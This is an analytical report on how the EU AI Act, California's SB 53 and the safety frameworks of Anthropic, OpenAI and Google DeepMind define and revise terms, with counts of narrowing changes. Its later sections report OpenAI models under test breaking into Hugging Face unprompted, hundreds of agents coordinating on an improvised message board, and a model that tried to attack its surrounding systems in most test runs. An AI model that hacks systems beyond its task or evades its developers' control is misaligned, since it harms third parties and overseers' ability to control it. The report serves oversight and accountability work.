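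If a camera photographs a marcher at 2 pm and police match the face at 2.20 pm, while the march is still going, the identification is probably real-time and the ban applies. If they match it the following week and post a fine, the ban probably doesn't apply. Later identification is a high-risk use that requires authorisation and a link to a criminal offence or one of a few other grounds, but those duties now start in December 2027. Until then, a government that can describe its system as delayed avoids both the ban and the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection law still applies.

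Any narrowing of "real-time" would lie in how the Hungarian police described their procedure, because Hungary did not write its own definition of the term. The march went ahead in June 2025 with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not penalise participants, so the question of what counts as a significant delay was left unanswered.

### What model publishers write

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Owners can describe each repository on a page called a "card". *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a University of Passau study, collected every public repository created up to 2 September 2026, one month after the Commission could start fining model developers. The team searched about 4.2 million cards for the Act's name, abbreviation and number, and two coders classified the 2,000 matches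 by hand. Many matches did not refer to the Act, in some cases because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language.

That left 1,394 cards that mention the Act, about one in 3,000. In 1,129 of them, the owner claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to someone, often the user. Only nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply.

One of the nine stated that the model was not a general-purpose AI model because the Act's threshold is 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The owner may have been right about the model, but its reason for avoiding the duties treated a rule of thumb as a legal limit. Another card stated only that no authority yet existed to certify the product, which is not really a claim that the Act does not apply. The team did not check whether any of the claims were correct.

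Probably far more than nine owners have decided that the Act doesn't cover them. The study could find only owners who mentioned the Act, and those who think it doesn't apply to them have no reason to mention it. About a million of the three million models have no card. The coders also excluded cards in other languages, and the search would have missed a German card that called the law the "KI-Verordnung" unless the card gave the regulation's number. The coders gave each card one label, so they might not have counted a passing claim of exemption in a longer statement about compliance. The companies with the most at stake are also more likely to keep such reasoning in legal memos.

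However, most of the silent owners may be right, because the platform is full of small models and lightly modified copies whose publishers have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models. A better test would look only at models large enough to be covered and check whether their owners had published a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, as even open-source developers must.

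Some owners changed what they offered. In one discussion, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired the models partly to prepare for the Act. Users accused each other of violations in only 15 discussions. Ten of these came from one person, whom others reported as a spammer in three cases.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission can fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million.

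The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

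Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so the Office must already have had a view on which providers belonged in that group. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A company that gives a false compute figure risks a fine for that answer, even if its model is below the threshold.

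The requests followed several security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of it under the Act. If so, OpenAI did not use the narrowest reading of "serious incident" to avoid reporting it.

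On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, although the duties depend on this.

The power to fine seems so far to have served as a threat behind these requests. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer has contested its classification. A developer would normally do so first in its notification to the Commission, and if the Commission agreed, there might be no public decision. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would not show which developers had persuaded the Commission to leave their models off.

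Developers are unlikely to escape a fine simply by waiting. The Commission's draft procedural rules would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The disputes over large platforms all reached a first judgment within three years. But developers whose models have until August 2027 to comply have little reason to contest a classification in public before then.

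## How company safety policies have redefined their terms

A company's safety framework isn't bound by any higher text, so readers can detect a narrowed term only by comparing the framework with its earlier versions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, make a useful comparison.

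Each changed term is coded "narrower" if the new wording leaves out models, threats or duties that the old wording covered and adds nothing comparable, "wider" if the reverse is true, and "unclear" if the change works both ways or the old wording was ambiguous. A narrower term isn't necessarily a mistake, since a company may drop a duty that did no good. The date of the next model release also matters, because a company gains most from a narrower term just before the old one would have applied.

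### Anthropic's first revision and the three-day delay

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and limits on use at each higher level, and required the company to retest its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The second version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months.

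Anthropic said that rushing makes tests worse, and that the extra three days had helped its staff draw out more of what the models could do. A fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, still triggered a new test regardless of the date. But a company that misses a deadline by three days does not need another three months to meet the next one. This change is narrower, and it came a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

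The same revision changed the threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks, each taking an expert two to eight hours, would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. From 2024, that level was only a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that models at this level did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company only to "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, at the checkpoint.

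Anthropic's other changes in October 2024 had mixed effects. It added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make a reasoned case that a model is far from each threshold. This case can include new evidence that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders can less easily tell when a company has failed to make one.

### The promise to define the next level

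In 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Without such a promise, a company could reach one level with no agreed way to tell when it had reached the next. Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the missing promise on the day of the release. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the 2023 text was outdated. After publication, Anthropic added, correctly, that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog and in a marked-up copy, but its main updates page mentioned only the replacement, a promise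 to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so defining a whole level in advance added complexity for little benefit. That objection to the old promise is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company could not have written warning-sign tests for each threshold separately. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy still left the details of ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". The 2026 rewrite stopped listing safeguards for future levels because Anthropic had come to see such lists as too rigid.

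### More insiders outside the security standard

The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Until May 2025, the standard covered theft by Anthropic's own staff, except by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff with access to systems that process the weights.

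The company called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each relevant threat. For biological weapons, it said the danger is that many people get hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) than through stolen weights. For automated AI research, it said the danger is that a model sabotages the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

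Critics replied that an unknown number of employees had such access, possibly including much of the technical staff. They also pointed out that the standard still promised protection against organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. A stolen model could spread widely even if the first thief had no interest in weapons.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the footnote because it could not meet the old version. Only people inside the company could know, since it had not published how its security compared with either version. The new footnote is clearly narrower, and no other change in the series suited the timing of a release as well.

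### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic described its 2025 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

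The argument is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, keeps a conditional promise to delay in an appendix. The promise covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

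Suppose a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind Anthropic. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it has no secure lead and not all its competitors are careful. The pressure to cut corners would also be greatest in this situation. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, which version 3.1 made explicit.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People had still got the impression, he wrote, that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, countered that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on in making important decisions. Both can be right. The 2023 text allowed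 revision, but a reader who took a job or supported a law because of the policy would have expected the company to do more than follow whatever version was current.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research institute GovAI, credited Anthropic with being honest about its constraints but warned that other developers might weaken their own commitments in response.

The rewrite also dropped two thresholds with less publicity. The 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones, and the changelog omits this change. The second dropped threshold was for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult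 to establish with confidence. The rewrite removed the threshold two weeks later.

Part of the old duty continued in another form. Under the old policy, a model at the entry-level threshold would have required a written case that it would not pursue harmful goals of its own. The rewrite added a threshold for systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, and this threshold applies to less capable models than the old one did.

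Anthropic also took on a new duty to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text and publish comments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company and elects most of its board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to order outside review of any report, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

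Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it treats as targets, not firm commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of them, an automated way to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months early.

### What counts as faster AI research

Anthropic's promise to delay and its duty to get an outside review now both depend on its threshold for automated AI research. The company has revised the definition of that threshold twice since the rewrite.

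In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, the company specified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. The two differ because researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so progress may speed up by much less. By the company's figures, if AI systems normally improve ninefold a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, doubling that rate means improving 81-fold in a year.

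Anthropic described this on its updates page as a minor clarification with no significant effect on the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match the original intent. The old wording supported either meaning, so it is unclear whether the change was a clarification or a substantive revision, although Anthropic chose the meaning that was harder to meet.

The July change is narrower. Anthropic considered whether the threshold would be met if overall progress were steady or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI tools, and decided that it would not. Suppose progress without AI help used to be ninefold a year, but a chip shortage would now cut it to threefold without AI tools. If the tools keep progress at ninefold, they have doubled its rate, since two years at threefold make ninefold. The threshold still isn't met, because progress is no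 faster than before.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. This makes sense if speed is the only danger, but AI that does half of a laboratory's research could also hide flaws in the next model, whatever the overall speed. The current definition partly covers this case, because the threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

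Anthropic soon declared that it had met the threshold even under the narrower definition. It did so on 10 November 2026 in an amendment to its share prospectus, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, which the definition allows. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Both actions suggest that Anthropic did not revise the definition only to avoid its consequences.

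### Novel chemical and biological weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its higher weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the 2025 policy, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons or speeding up its existing work. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, and the weapon must be able to do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

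The current wording covers private groups, including a team with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs. But it leaves out a model that only speeds up a state's existing programme, which might be the more likely case. The effect of the change is therefore unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on this change and the one to the AI research threshold. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

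### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, a day before releasing o3. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

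The first version had also tracked persuasion, nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's general ability to act on its own. OpenAI removed persuasion. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of "research categories", along with long-term autonomy and self-replication. OpenAI studies these categories further but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

These removals follow from a new test for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion almost inevitably fails this test, since propaganda tends to work slowly and through many small effects. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and that its own usage rules already forbid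 political manipulation.

Zvi rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In the framework's first version, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Society alone could hardly be expected to cope with such a model. Zvi also asked o3 for its opinion, and it described OpenAI's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

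OpenAI's new version also lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The reduction must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has already released such a model, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay lapses if a rival is merely close.

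Some changes widened the framework. OpenAI began to study whether models deliberately underperform in safety tests or undermine the safeguards placed on them. It also required protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use once a model reaches High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, called this much better than the earlier text. But it described the sections on safeguards as so vague about the required level of assurance that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

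The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In it, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.

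Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release two days later, apparently before the company had finished the rewrite. If so, Astra was at least not judged under a definition written with its test results in view.

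### Google DeepMind adds lower thresholds

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It is built on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In September 2025, the company "sharpened" these definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Sharper definitions can exclude some models, but the company also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

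The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones in certain domains. An outside analysis, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged these levels and a stricter security standard to be improvements. It found the new governance section thin because the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind also merged the misalignment and AI research risk areas, and the effect is unclear.

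### Counting the changes

The first table lists every coded change. It omits wording corrections and changes to internal procedure that affect no model, threat or public duty.

| Version | Narrower | Wider | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Longer test interval; self-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint; basic security standard drops two kinds of attack; lighter safeguards for internal and trusted users | AI research threshold | Reasoned case replaces fixed tests |
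| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level dropped | Threshold for state weapons programmes | AI research threshold split in two |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded | None | None |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Conditional promise to delay; nuclear and radiological weapons dropped; entry-level researcher threshold dropped | Sabotage threshold; risk reports with outside review | None |
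| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | Meaning of doubled progress |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | None | Trust can order outside review | None |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | None | None | Novel weapons threshold |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress excluded; fewer staff must see full risk reports; reports may leave out the last 30 days | Redactions must be disclosed | Outside reviewers may divide up a report |
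| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological threats moved; autonomy and self-replication moved; rival-release clause | Research on models that evade tests or safeguards; protection against misaligned models in internal use | "Low" and "medium" levels dropped |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | None | Harmful manipulation | Sharper definitions |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | None | Tracked levels; stricter security standard | Two risk areas merged |

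| Company | Narrower | Wider | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 16 | 11 | 8 | 35 |

Narrower changes outnumber wider ones by about three to two. The ranking of the companies is less reliable, because Anthropic publishes more versions and keeps a more detailed changelog, so more of its changes can be counted. A company that rewrote its framework once, in general terms, would score better. The totals also weight every change equally, so the end of Anthropic's unconditional promise counts the same as a 30-day allowance in its reports.

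Several of the changes that narrowed Anthropic's policy affected duties that were about to apply. The company had just missed the test deadline, its promise to define ASL-4 was about to fall due, and it had become hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold. By contrast, its models were still some way from the AI research and state weapons thresholds when it added them, though the sabotage threshold soon applied. An innocent explanation is that a company discovers the flaws in a threshold only when a model gets close to it.

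Three of the revisions came within eight days before a model release: Anthropic's in October 2024 and May 2025, and OpenAI's in April 2025. The timing alone doesn't show that the companies revised their policies to suit those models. If a company releases a model every two months, about one revision in eight will fall within such a window by chance, and preparing a release also makes staff reread the policy. A company could remove the suspicion by testing its next model against both the old and the new wording.

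### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

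The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of systemic-risk models to show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess their safety framework at least every 12 months. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The company must give the AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it.

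Neither set of rules requires a company to get approval before it narrows a term. SB 53 makes the published framework binding, but the developer writes the thresholds, so it can reduce its own legal duty by amending the text and giving a reason. It has to give a reason only for a "material modification", and it is the first to decide whether an edit is material. If it concludes that an edit only clarifies the text, it doesn't have to justify the change. The EU code leaves less room for this, because it requires a changelog for every update.

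Both sets of rules also apply to whichever document the company presents as its legal framework, which need not be the one the public knows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the Californian law and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that it deals with definitions like SB 53's in separate compliance documents. SB 53's definition begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below OpenAI's "severe harm".

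The legal documents can therefore be broader than the voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, both of which the company had cut back in its voluntary framework a year earlier. The EU code requires signatories to assess both risks, so OpenAI could not drop them from that document just by deciding to stop tracking them.

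## Disputes in 2025 and 2026 over whether a model met a definition

A company can reduce its duties under its safety policy without changing the wording, because it is the first to decide whether each new model meets the policy's definitions. Critics have disputed several of these decisions since spring 2025.

### "Frontier" and "experimental" in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. The company said it did so because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A day after the release, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release". If "frontier model" covers only a company's strongest model, OpenAI can release weaker ones without publishing safety findings, even if they outperform the previous year's best.

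Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and called it "experimental". People could use it for about three weeks before Google published its safety document.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now makes both arguments harder. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so whether a model qualifies depends on how much compute its training used. A developer must publish a short transparency report when it "deploys" such a model, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Labeling the model "experimental" does not remove this duty. However, the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to third parties "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A company could claim that a public trial is mainly for collecting feedback,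 though this would be hard to defend for a model it sells by subscription.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy"

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well protected) targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws.

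OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model met this definition, but it did not conclude that the model met it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three benchmarks that OpenAI uses as warning signs, which the company considers necessary but not sufficient for meeting the definition. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark linked to that skill, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a small gap of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each).

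Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has several duties when it rates a model High in cybersecurity. One is to protect against misalignment when it uses the model heavily internally, which means catching a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections.

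OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, so the duty did not apply. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the new model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

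OpenAI treated missing evidence in opposite ways in its two decisions about this model. It decided that protections against hacking were required because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. It decided that protections for autonomy were not required because the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in substitute tests, although OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Under the cybersecurity standard, OpenAI would have had to add the autonomy protections unless it could show that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

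It is hard to say whether this was an honest clarification, because OpenAI published its condition in the system card of the model that the condition exempted. The Midas Project said the company should have clarified the rules before the release. That would have shown readers how OpenAI understood the text when no product depended on the answer.

SB 53 made these disputes a legal matter, because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but it excuses a misleading statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Unclear wording in the framework would therefore be a good defence against a charge of misleading the public. The duty to comply has no such exception. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and it might read doubtful wording against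 the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's reading stands unless the attorney general or a court decides otherwise.

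OpenAI has had a separate document for the Californian law since May 2026, and by July Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Anyone making a similar complaint today would therefore also have to find the broken promise in that separate document.

### The "Critical" threshold and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without being told to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

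On 7 August, OpenAI restated the two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can find and exploit, on a sufficient scale, "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish.

| Wording of the threshold | What is known about July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days "of all severity levels" | The models exploited several, but their range of severity is uncertain | Unclear |
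| In "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They broke into one platform, plus a few accounts on other services | Probably not |
| "Without human intervention" | Nobody directed the attack | Yes |
| Or: "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | They planned and completed the whole break-in | Probably |
| Against "hardened targets" | This depends on how well Hugging Face had protected itself | Unclear |
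| Given "only a high level desired goal" | OpenAI set them a hacking test but did not name Hugging Face as a target | Probably |

The case for the first way is weak, because one break-in cannot show that a model could do the same to "many" critical systems. Johnston, who thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading, acknowledged the doubt about severity. Meeting the severity requirement might require an attack that gave complete control of a computer's operating system.

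The second way fits much better. The main uncertainty is what counts as "hardened", since a company could say after almost any successful attack that the target had not been hardened enough. Calvin said that the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

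The threshold also applies to one model at a time, but many agents running on at least two models carried out the break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had improvised and that about 700 joined the attack. A group of agents might manage an attack that none of them could manage alone. The definition does not specify whether that ability belongs to the model, and companies increasingly use models in groups.

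### What OpenAI decided

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its board under the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not designated the prototype as Critical. It does not seem to have published any level for the prototype.

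OpenAI described the prototype as "internal-only" and "never intended for public release". That doesn't affect the rating, because its framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development "irrespective of deployment plans". The company deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. These were roughly the steps a Critical rating would have required, but OpenAI took them without a rating, so outsiders didn't learn where the threshold lies.

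OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all training and tests that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". The monitoring requirement depends on a comparison with a named model rather than on the words "High" or "Critical". This leaves less room for argument about adjectives like "hardened", but OpenAI still makes the comparison itself.

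Astra's rating shows how OpenAI applies the Critical definition when it does reach a conclusion. Its experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and in both the model found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The company also used private and public benchmarks. Its summary of the threshold mentions "many well-protected systems" and no person "guiding each step", but omits the phrase about all levels of severity. If OpenAI treated a browser and an operating system as good evidence for "many" systems, it read the term fairly broadly, to its own disadvantage. That reading would have strengthened the case that the prototype met the definition, though the public evidence about the prototype comes from a single incident rather than planned tests.

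The rating covers a model's abilities but not how likely it is to use them. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems when they couldn't solve their assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did. Astra still has the higher rating because it is better at hacking. A company could therefore truthfully say that a model was only High even though it was more likely to break out than one rated Critical. The framework deals with this through the protections against misalignment that were in dispute in February.

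Those protections came up again in July. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity, so both conditions OpenAI had stated in February seemed to be met. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI explained that it had switched off its deployment safeguards for the test to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and large training runs and had not covered every run with tools.

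That explanation also makes the meaning of "deployment" important. The framework requires protection in "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could say that a test is not a deployment, however many agents take part. This reading fits the ordinary sense of deployment as putting something to work, but it excludes testing, when a company is most likely to run its strongest model with the fewest restrictions.

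### SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident"

California law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. A developer must report any such incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

| Kind of incident | July 2026 | Met? |
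|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Damage far below the minimum | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring, outside certain tests, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Evidence on each part | Disputed |

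The second kind depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The July incident matched the last two descriptions and falls outside the second kind only because the damage was too small.

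The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require harm. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI considered whether the incident qualified in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that it might meet one or more of the required elements, but that it was far less clear that it met them all.

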